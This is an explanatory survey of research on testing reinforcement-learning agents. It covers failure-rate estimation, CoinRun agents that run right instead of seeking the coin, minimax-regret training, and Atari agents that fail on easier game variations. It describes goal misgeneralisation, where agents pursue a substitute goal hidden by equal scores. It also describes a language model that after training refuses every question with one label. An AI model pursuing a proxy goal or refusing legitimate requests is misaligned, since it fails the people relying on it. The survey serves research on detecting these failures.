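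A pendulum experiment in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) shows how misleading a focused test can be. A hand-written controller had to keep the pendulum near upright despite random twists, and it could fail by letting the pendulum fall left or right. The true failure rate, estimated from ten million random rollouts, was about 2 in 100,000. The researchers then ran each estimation method ten times, with 50,000 rollouts each time.

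| Method | Average error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −39% | 81% |
| Cross-entropy method | −54% | 53% |
| SPAIS | −4% | 6% |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the failures it has already found. Here it learned to twist the pendulum in only one direction, so it found one of the two kinds of fall and underestimated the failure rate by about half. Its error had a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points over the ten repetitions, so repeating it would have seemed to confirm the wrong answer. Random testing was less accurate on average, but its results varied so much that they were clearly unreliable. A random test of 50,000 rollouts is expected to contain one failure, but more than a third of such tests contain none.

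SPAIS, the researchers' method, chooses each disturbance according to the current state. It learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, which produced both kinds of fall. It also had the smallest average errors in the other three problems (a car at a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft avoiding another and an F-16 avoiding the ground). However, SPAIS has to run the system many times while it learns, whereas Uesato and colleagues' method can begin with the training log.

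*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates a target language model's failure rate in two ways, using the same batch of answers from a version of the model that fails more often. In one example, this version produced 124 failures in 1,024 answers. The first method reweights those failures by how likely the target model is to write them. The second extrapolates the logarithm of the failure rate along a straight line from the failure-prone version to the target. Reweighting misses failures that the failure-prone version rarely produces, while extrapolation is inaccurate if the relationship isn't linear. A large gap between the two estimates means at least one is unreliable.

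### Newer ways of searching for failures

Several later studies use the training log to find failures without estimating their overall rate. Like Uesato and colleagues, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) train a classifier on the log in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. Their tool, Indago, alters candidate conditions step by step to raise the predicted risk, whereas Uesato and colleagues only rank random candidates by it. Indago found 50% more failures than ranking did on the three kinds of task that Xu and colleagues later used.

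Some of Indago's searches start from failures in the training log, so they may find the same failures again. Xu and colleagues therefore counted only failures in conditions that differed from every failure in the log. They also replaced the classifier with a world model, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold, and trained it on the observations and actions in the log. For each candidate condition, the model predicts several episodes and averages their predicted chances of failure. The table shows how many new failures the simulator confirmed in 50 tests, averaged over ten runs.

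| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Road driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.5 | 4 or fewer | Fewer than 1 |
| One classifier, ranking | 2.0 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| One classifier, step-by-step search | 4.8 | 10.8 | 5.7 |
| One world model, ranking | 4.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Ten classifiers, ranking | 2.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| Ten world models, ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |

Even simple ranking by one classifier did much better than random testing. The step-by-step search more than doubled the new failures found for parking but gave no advantage for the humanoid, so Indago's lead over ranking is less consistent than the earlier total suggests. Ten world models beat ten classifiers on all three tasks and, combined with the step-by-step search, found 14.5 failures for parking.

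Predicting the whole episode with the world model made the most difference for road driving, where a failure depends on how the car takes a series of bends. It made almost no difference for the humanoid, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls. The approach still assumes that later agents resemble earlier ones, because the world model learns to predict actions from the training log without using the final policy.

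As with other deliberately hard tests, these counts can't be used as failure rates. The logs aren't a representative sample either. The final driving agent failed on 12.8% of the logged roads, but in random testing it failed on fewer than one in 50 new roads.

Many failures may also come from a single weakness. In road driving, a genetic search guided by ten world models produced about 37 failures in 50 tests, but 33 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. Failures on slightly altered versions of the same bend would have counted as new. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) therefore extends Indago to look for conditions that differ from each other as well as conditions that seem risky.

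*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) tests a four-legged robot and compares a search for varied failures with one that concentrates on the boundary between success and failure. With 30 tests, the search for varied failures found more kinds of failure and more severe ones. A predictor trained on its results classified failures with 80% accuracy, compared with 70% for the boundary search. The comparison used only two random seeds, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

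An engineer can also use predicted risk to choose new training data. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a specialist policy on risky situations and keeps the original policy for ordinary ones. The specialist takes over when predicted risk crosses a threshold. The combined systems reduced failure rates by 59–67% in walking and object-handling tasks, and by 8–25% on benchmarks for robots that follow verbal instructions.

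## CoinRun agents that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin

A failure predictor learns from the failures in the training log, so it can't learn about a failure that the training environment made impossible. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen.

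### A game for measuring generalisation

The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles between them kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so researchers can produce as many different ones as they need.

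Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents with PPO on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on an unlimited supply. They tested all nine on new levels from the same generator. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on the new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent, which trained on about two million levels, did best.

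Every test level had a new layout, but the coin was always at the far right, so a policy that ran right and ignored the coin would have scored as well as one that looked for it. Cobbe and colleagues also built a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered across the level. Running right isn't enough there, but they trained separate agents for it rather than testing the original ones on it.

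### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin. The coin was visible on the screen, so a single policy could have collected it in both versions of the game.

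The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately.

- In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. They measured this in the training environments.
- In goal misgeneralisation, the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. They measured this in levels with randomly placed coins.

Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than a failure of capability, because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

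They also propose a formal way to tell the two apart, which compares two explanations of the agent's path τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing a goal *R*. The second is its probability if the agent is following a fixed rule *d* that links observations to actions. The weights η are prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low but the first explanation is more probable on average. In a small grid, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for paths that led straight to the goal's old position, and 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it is more useful as a definition than as a test.

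### How little variation was enough

Langosco and colleagues then trained several agents, varying the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when that share was only 2%, and larger shares reduced it further.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, about 100 million training levels and ten runs per setting. They varied how far the coin could be from the right end of the level during training. When it could be anywhere in the rightmost 20%, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the test levels, including near the start. So the agents could learn to look for the coin from either a few coins in any position or many coins slightly out of place.

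From each run, Shah and colleagues kept the version of the policy with the highest mean reward in periodic evaluations during training. In the runs where the coin never moved, this rule selected policies that ran right instead of pursuing the coin, and the researchers could not have detected this from the rewards recorded in those runs.

### Why equal scores cannot be separated

Suppose an engineer has to choose between two checkpoints, a coin-seeker and a right-runner. The table gives invented percentages for how often each one collects the coin.

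| Environment variation | Coin-seeker | Right-runner |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 95 | 95 |
| New textures | 95 | 95 |
| New enemies | 95 | 95 |
| New layouts | 95 | 95 |
| Coin moved | 95 | 60 |

If the engineer tests only the first four variations, both checkpoints have a mean of 95, a worst score of 95 and a CVaR of 95. Their spread is 0, and so is their regret relative to the other candidate. Any other measure will also give a tie, because it is a function of the scores:

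$$M_k=f(S_{1,k},\,S_{2,k},\,\dots,\,S_{E,k})$$

If two columns contain the same numbers, *f* returns the same result for both, however sophisticated *f* is. More rollouts don't help, because they only bring both estimates closer to 95. With few rollouts, the scores might be 96 and 94, and the selection rule would choose by luck.

The same conclusion follows from Bayes' rule. Write *D* for all the test results so far:

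$$\frac{P(\text{seeker}\mid D)}{P(\text{runner}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{seeker})}{P(D\mid\text{runner})}\times\frac{P(\text{seeker})}{P(\text{runner})}$$

Both policies are equally likely to produce the results, so the first fraction on the right is 1, and the engineer's odds are the same after 10,000 tests as before the first. Those odds may already favour the right-runner, since Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one.

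Even a detailed record of movements may not distinguish a policy that seeks the coin from one that runs right. As long as the coin lies at the right end, both may run right and jump over the same obstacles. To tell them apart, the engineer has to move the coin or examine the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a case where examining the policy worked. An agent was trained in a grid where the goal and a patch of lava never moved, and its policy was a decision tree that people could read. The tree showed that the agent had learned a route that suited only this arrangement, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved.

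Neural networks are much harder to interpret, and a CoinRun agent may contain little information about the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, allowed CoinRun agents to ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved performance, but agents that relied on their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, a coin in the wrong place wouldn't make the situation look unfamiliar to the agent.

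### When return favours the wrong policy

An agent that has learned to run right can still earn a respectable return after the coin is moved, because it can touch the coin in passing. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way as Langosco and colleagues and tested it in 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a script that randomly alternated between three ways of moving right. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one test level, it kept jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind it.

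Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that an agent trained with a fixed coin earned nearly the same reward as before. In a similar comparison, however, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy that treated it as invisible would have, so they may not have ignored it completely.

These accidental successes can make the wrong policy rank first. Suppose the engineer compares an early checkpoint, which heads for the coin but often dies, with a later one, which runs right very skilfully. The following results are invented.

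| Result in 100 levels with a moved coin | Clumsy coin-seeker | Skilled right-runner |
|---|---|---|
| Collected the coin | 52 | 59 |
| Reached the end without the coin | 3 | 35 |
| Died or got stuck | 45 | 6 |
| Collected the coin when it was invisible | 25 | 59 |

The right-runner has the higher return, 59 to 52, but the other rows show that it often finishes without the coin and does just as well when the coin is invisible. An engineer should therefore record how each rollout ended and whether the agent passed the coin without turning towards it, then repeat the same levels with an invisible coin. Placing some coins away from the usual route, such as on a high platform, also helps because a right-runner would rarely touch them there.

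Armstrong and colleagues also tested a remedy called ACE, a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, and the agent trained with it collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. ACE used unlabelled images from the test environments to form two guesses about what the reward was for, and a person chose the right one, which supplied the information missing from the training scores. The agent then practised in those environments, which the standard agent never did, so the comparison shows little about how well ACE would work without such practice.

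### Varying every feature that accompanies the goal

An obvious fix is to vary the coin's position during training and, more generally, every feature that coincides with the goal. The results with 2% of levels and 20% of positions suggest that a little variation helps a lot.

The number of features is less of an obstacle than it seems. Suppose *n* features coincide with the goal in training, and a test generator varies them independently so that each one differs from the goal in half the levels. The chance that at least one feature still coincides with the goal in all of *m* test levels is at most

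$$n\times 2^{-m}$$

For 1,000 features and 20 levels, this is about 0.1%. The engineer needs more than 20 levels to measure success rates, but doesn't need a separate test for every feature.

Failures that depend on a combination of features are harder to find. If a policy fails only when ten features all differ from the goal, one level in 1,024 will expose the failure. The engineer then needs to test about 3,000 levels for a 95% chance of seeing it, which is still feasible in a fast simulator.

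The greater difficulty is that someone has to think of each feature to vary. In the CoinRun training levels, going to the coin, going right and going to the end wall all produce the same behaviour. Moving the coin shows whether the agent goes to it, but doesn't distinguish going right from going to the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. The agent's critic, the part of PPO that predicts future reward, had learned something different. It gave the highest values just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its predictions.

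Episode length is even easier to overlook as a feature that accompanies the goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. The researchers trained it in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it in episodes of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting useless shields and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

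The researchers designed most of these examples to produce the failure, so the examples don't show how common it is. One of Shah and colleagues' cases arose unplanned, in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its own negative rewards.

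Shah and colleagues point out that training always leaves many features of the world fixed. They imagine an assistant that learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for its user's meetings, and keeps booking them when she prefers video calls. Varying features protects against the substitute goals that designers can imagine and simulate. Sony AI's team had a large test suite for GT Sophy, but didn't think to test the agent behind a distant opponent until after it had lost a race.

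### Minimax regret and rare levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies whether training can find levels that reveal which goal an agent has learned, without a designer who knows what to look for. In one of its games, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. A mouse that has only learned to go to the corner gets the cheese when it is there, but misses it in most levels where it is elsewhere.

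They first analysed training that maximises average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most α below the optimum. Training that stops within ε of the optimum may therefore end with this policy if α is no larger than ε. For example, with α = 1% and ε = 2%, the policy gets a nearly optimal average return in training but may fail in almost every level once the cheese is moved.

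Minimax regret removes this possibility in theory. Here an adversary chooses the levels where the policy's return falls furthest below the best attainable. Write *G*(π; Λ) for the average regret of policy π when levels come from the distribution Λ. The researchers assume that the policy can observe the whole level, so an optimal policy has no regret anywhere. If training gets within ε of the minimum, then

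$$\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)\le\varepsilon
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\le\varepsilon$$

The second inequality follows because the deployment distribution is one the adversary could have chosen. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret when the adversary concentrates on levels where the cheese has moved. The result assumes that such levels are available in training and that their reward is correct.

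The experiments compared this approach with domain randomisation over a fixed distribution of levels. The table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed to avoid goal misgeneralisation.

| Game | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | 1% |
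| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

These shares differ by a factor of ten, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun isn't a safe rule for other tasks. Regret-based training usually needed a smaller share. In the first game, every regret-based method was robust when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some were robust with even fewer.

One of these methods stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, called ACCEL, also makes random changes to stored levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first used changes that could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so if the cheese was never moved in the original levels, the adversary had no distinguishing levels to amplify. When the changes could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralisation even if the original distribution contained none. An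 adversary can therefore find a distinguishing level that no designer anticipated, but only if the level generator can produce it.

In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated the best attainable return from the highest return achieved so far in each level. This estimate was probably too low in levels with few chests, where high returns were hard to achieve by chance. When given the exact best attainable return, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tested.

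Regret against the best candidate in a results matrix can also be low when every candidate does poorly, as the example of the three walking checkpoints under pushes showed. If all 20 checkpoints from a run simply run right and collect between 57% and 60% of moved coins, none has a regret above 3 points in the moved-coin row.

### Which goal a policy learns

Chance can also decide which substitute goal a policy learns. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour instead of shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) studied this preference using more than 1,000 agents and 10 million episodes in a simplified maze. It found that the agents detected the goal through one particular colour channel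 of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and repeating the training with a different random seed could change the preference. If a checkpoint from one run passes a moved-goal test, that is therefore only weak evidence that checkpoints from another run would pass.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a test that records which goal an agent pursues. They trained agents to reach objects of a certain colour and shape, either one object throughout or two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. The test covered 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. To summarise an agent's preferences, they gave each object a score so that

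$$P(A\text{ before }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted which object the agents preferred in about 90% of the other pairs. So the agents behaved fairly consistently outside training, even though training had never required them to choose between two such objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so an engineer who tests only for the latest goal may miss an earlier one.

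*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that further training can raise one set of a language model's scores while lowering another. The researchers taught a small model to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. On the same questions, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with label A and fell from 40% to 0% with label B.

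The researchers also analysed a simplified model of this training, in which reinforcement learning changes only the weights *w* of several fixed policies. For two policies *i* and *j* that share the highest training reward *r*\*, their equations imply

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j}=(w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar r)$$

where *r̄* is the current average reward. If policy *i* starts with the larger weight, its lead over *j* grows for as long as the average is below the maximum. Applied to CoinRun, this would mean that training with a fixed coin increases whatever initial advantage the right-runner has over the coin-seeker, even though both earn the same reward.

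Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the failure into their model and don't expect natural failures to look much like it. But it has the same consequence for choosing a checkpoint as the fixed coin. An engineer who tests only questions labelled A would prefer the final checkpoint, which refuses every question labelled B.

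## Atari agents that fail when the game is made easier

Moving the coin in CoinRun left the levels about as hard as before. If a change makes a game easier and the agent's score still falls, added difficulty can't be the reason. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Atari games, classic console games that researchers have long used to test reinforcement learning, then tested them on easier versions without further training.

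### Editing a game in its memory

HackAtari is a collection of variations on more than 30 Atari games. The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari changes a game while it runs by overwriting values in the console's simulated memory.

- In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The opponent's paddle moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. The variation holds the opponent still whenever the ball moves towards the agent.
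- In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. The variation stops all the cars.
- In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. The variation removes the monkeys and the coconuts.

The main comparison covers 32 variations of 17 games: Amidar, Asterix, Bank Heist, Bowling, Boxing, Breakout, Fishing Derby, Freeway, Frostbite, James Bond, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, River Raid, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game using PPO, IMPALA (which learns from many copies of the game running in parallel) or one of four methods that learn to predict future reward: DQN, C51, i-DQN and MDQN.

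### How far the scores fell

The table shows scores in the original game and after the change. Each agent's score is the average of the middle half of its results, which reduces the influence of unusual episodes. The table leaves out C51, which was not available for every game. The last column gives the average score for people who had just learned the game.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | MDQN | People |
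|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent holds still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → −18 | 20 → −16 | −15 → −12 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 6,198 → 0 | 8,349 → 28 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,588 → 81 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders, shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 6,183 → 820 | 238 → 287 |
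| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 | −3 → −1 |

Raw scores can mislead because a change may also alter how many points are on offer. The researchers therefore subtract the score of an agent that acts at random:

$$\text{performance change}=\frac{(M_{\text{mod}}-R_{\text{mod}})-(M_{\text{orig}}-R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}}-R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

*M* is the agent's score and *R* is the random agent's score, in either the modified or the original game. A value of −100% means the agent has lost its whole advantage over random play. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions, so the change is −85% for PPO and −10% for IMPALA.

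The correction for random play matters most in Asterix, where one variation raises the random score from 219 to 2,062. MDQN's raw score falls by only 10%, from 5,116 to 4,594, but its corrected performance change is −48%. The formula becomes unreliable when an agent barely beats random play in the original game. PPO's raw score in Bowling rises from 67 to 80, but the random score rises from 63 to 90, which gives a corrected change of −369%.

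IMPALA lost more than half its advantage in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also gave to people, and the other deep agents generally lost more. IMPALA's average over all the variations was still higher than that of expert human players. The researchers suggest that IMPALA's network or training method may explain this, but the paper can't separate these explanations, partly because its main text and appendix describe different networks for PPO.

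Some agents scored higher when the game was made easier. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stayed still, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106 and DQN's from 59,269 to 235,031, but PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244.

### The comparison with people

To check that the variations were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited players online and analysed results from 128 of them. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Average scores rose from the original to the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze.

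This comparison favours people in two ways. Everyone played the variation last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. People could also adapt during their 15 minutes, while the agents' policies stayed fixed. The averages are imprecise because each game had only eight or nine players. For Frostbite with still floes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

The agents did not always end up worse than people. After the colour change in Boxing, they scored about the same as the human players, who had been poor at the original game too. The human results are most useful as evidence that a variation is playable. In Freeway, for example, people raised their average from 18 crossings to 36, so the stopped cars did not make the road impossible to cross.

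### What an easier variation reveals

When a walking robot slips on ice, its lower score may reflect a harder task, a flaw in the policy, or both. Regret makes the difference between harder and easier variations precise. Write *V*\*(*e*) for the best attainable return in environment *e* and *J*(π, *e*) for the return of policy π. When the environment changes from *e* to *e′*, regret grows by

$$\left[V^*(e')-V^*(e)\right]+\left[J(\pi,e)-J(\pi,e')\right]$$

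The second bracket is the drop in the policy's score. On ice, the first bracket is negative and may cancel the drop entirely. If the variation is easier, meaning the best attainable return is no lower than before, the first bracket is zero or positive. Regret then grows by at least as much as the score drops, even if nobody knows the best attainable return.

Kangaroo doesn't clearly meet this condition. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safer but also removes the points for punching them. Blüml and colleagues note that the agents preferred fighting enemies to rescuing the joey, so part of the drop from 13,525 to 0 reflects points that were no longer available. People averaged 2,431 in the same variation, so PPO still missed many points it could have earned. The scoring system, which gives many points for fighting, explains the failure more than a misleading cue does.

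Pong is a better example of a misleading cue. The agent still has to return the same ball, and the main change is that the opponent's height no longer indicates the ball's. An earlier study, which Blüml and colleagues cite, found that agents relied on the opponent's position and did worse when the researchers hid the opponent. Maps of the image regions that influence an agent's decisions don't reveal this reliance, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

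### A misleading cue or an unfamiliar input

A network can also fail simply because it has never processed anything like the new input. Several HackAtari results support this objection. Colouring the Boxing player red leaves the rules and movements unchanged, yet it wiped out the score of every deep agent. The PPO agents receive greyscale images, so the new colour changes only the brightness of their input. In River Raid, changing the colours reduced PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, far below random play's 1,476. Shifting the Space Invaders shields by one pixel, which people often don't notice, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314.

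Unfamiliar colours can't explain all of the failures. The researchers also tested six versions of PPO that receive the objects in a scene, for example as masks or coordinates, instead of the raw image. After the colour change in Boxing, five of them kept nearly all of their score and the sixth fell from 94 to 80. When the floes in Frostbite stayed still, none of the six scored more than 70, whereas they had scored between 265 and 2,821 in the original game.

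A small change to the image can hurt an agent more than a large one. Colouring all the blocks in Breakout red changed PPO's score from 391 to 413, but colouring the much smaller paddle and ball red reduced it to 4.

Even an agent that receives exact coordinates may never have encountered a floe that stands still, so the Frostbite result could reflect an unfamiliar situation instead of a particular cue. To confirm a cue, the engineer needs a change for which the two explanations predict different mistakes. In Pong, the engineer could make the opponent follow the ball at a fixed distance *d* above it. Suppose the agent's paddle height depends on both objects:

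$$y_{\text{agent}}=a+b\,y_{\text{ball}}+c\,y_{\text{opponent}}$$

In the ordinary game, the ball and the opponent are at nearly the same height, so the data determine only the sum of the paddle's dependence on the ball (*b*) and on the opponent (*c*). If the opponent instead stays *d* pixels above the ball, the paddle shifts by *c* × *d* for the same path of the ball. An agent that relies entirely on the opponent (*c* = 1) will place its paddle 20 pixels too high when the opponent is 20 pixels above the ball, and 20 pixels too low when the opponent is 20 pixels below it. An agent that fails only because the scene is unfamiliar would not be expected to miss in the direction of the offset.

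Both kinds of brittleness count against a policy, but they need different remedies. Varying the colours during training may help the Boxing agent, while the Pong agent needs to train against opponents that move in different ways.

### Adding noise instead of simplifying

Random noise is an easier variation to design, because nobody has to guess which cue the policy uses. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, added it to the transition probabilities of simplified versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout. If an action in state *s* leads to state *s′* with probability *p*, the new probability is

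$$p_\delta(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{|S|\,p(s'\mid s,a)+\delta_{s'}}{|S|+\sum_{x}\delta_{x}}$$

|*S*| is the number of states, and each δ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 or 0.5. The noise allows moves that the original rules forbid, such as a ghost jumping to a distant square. As printed, the formula can produce negative probabilities. If the program sets negative values of δ to zero, random jumps make up about 4% of transitions at the lower noise level and 17% at the higher one.

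The researchers trained some agents without noise and others in the noisy game, then tested both groups in the noisy game. The agents trained without noise often scored higher, even though the others had trained under the test conditions. This happened in all three games and with two learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. It also happened with some more natural changes to the games. For example, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

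In some cases, including one of the PacMan mazes with randomly moving ghosts, the agents trained in noise did better. Bono and colleagues connect these exceptions to exploration, because the two groups had tended to try different combinations of states and actions during training. The paper also reports a positive correlation (0.43 for PacMan) between this difference in exploration and the advantage of the agents trained without noise. But by the paper's own definitions, the correlation should be negative if this explanation is right, so the comparison of groups is the clearer evidence.

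The advantage must come from how the agents learn, because the best possible policy for the noisy game can't do worse there than any other policy. Each agent trained for only 1,000 episodes, and noise makes it harder to learn which actions work in so few. The agents in the main experiments stored a separate value for every combination of state and action. They had no network that an unfamiliar image could mislead, so we can learn little from the results about the HackAtari failures.

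The study gives a reason to keep policies trained without noise among the candidate checkpoints, even if the robot will work in noisy conditions. It also shows a risk in estimating regret with a second agent trained in the test environment, as Dennis and colleagues do. If the second agent scores lower than the candidate, the estimated regret is negative, although true regret never is.

Noise is also a weak test of whether a policy relies on misleading cues. If 4% of Pong's transitions are random, the opponent still follows the ball most of the time, so a policy that relies on the opponent can still do well. Noise mainly tests how well a policy recovers from disturbances. It also usually makes the game harder, so a drop in score is ambiguous in the same way as a drop on ice.

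### When every checkpoint fails

In the Bank Heist variation, all five deep agents tested scored 0. If these were five checkpoints from one run, adding this row to the results matrix would lower every checkpoint's mean but leave their order unchanged. As in the example of the robot with motors too weak to walk, the worst score would no longer separate the checkpoints, and their regret relative to the best candidate would be 0 in this row.

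The engineer first has to check whether the variation is possible, and people's average score of 242 shows that it is. The row is therefore a reason to reject the whole run and change the training, unless the policy will never encounter these conditions. If retraining isn't possible, the engineer can leave the row out when ranking the checkpoints and report the failure separately.

A milder version of the same change may give the candidates different scores, but those scores won't necessarily rank them correctly. HackAtari has several versions of Freeway with stopped cars, including an "edge" version that, judging by its name, parks them at the side of the screen.

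| Freeway version | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | MDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 32 | 31 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| One random car stopped | 16 | 22 | 21 | 22 | 16 | 24 |
| All cars stopped, edge version | 6 | 34 | 39 | 11 | 0 | 40 |
| All cars stopped | 0 | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

MDQN ranks first with one stopped car and in the edge version, where it makes more crossings than in the original game. In the last version it almost never crosses, and only IMPALA does well. PPO, MDQN and C51 can therefore cope with stopped cars only when the cars are in certain places. An engineer who tested only one of these versions could draw the wrong conclusion about any of these four agents.

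The table compares different algorithms, which probably differ more from each other than checkpoints from one run do. Blüml and colleagues tested only finished agents, so their results don't show whether a checkpoint saved halfway through training would have done better in the easier games. Bono and colleagues tested their agents after every ten training episodes, but they report averages over 500 agents, which don't show how the checkpoints of any single run differ. It is therefore unknown whether selecting among checkpoints could avoid such failures. An early Pong checkpoint might still follow the ball, or the agent might rely on the opponent from the moment it learns to play.

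### Faster and more precise tests

Testing many checkpoints in many variations is now much faster. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 40 Atari games so that thousands of copies run in parallel on one graphics processor. With images as input, the games run about five times as fast on average as the fastest earlier versions. Training PPO for 100 million steps takes about 32 minutes on average, or 8 minutes if it receives object positions instead of images.

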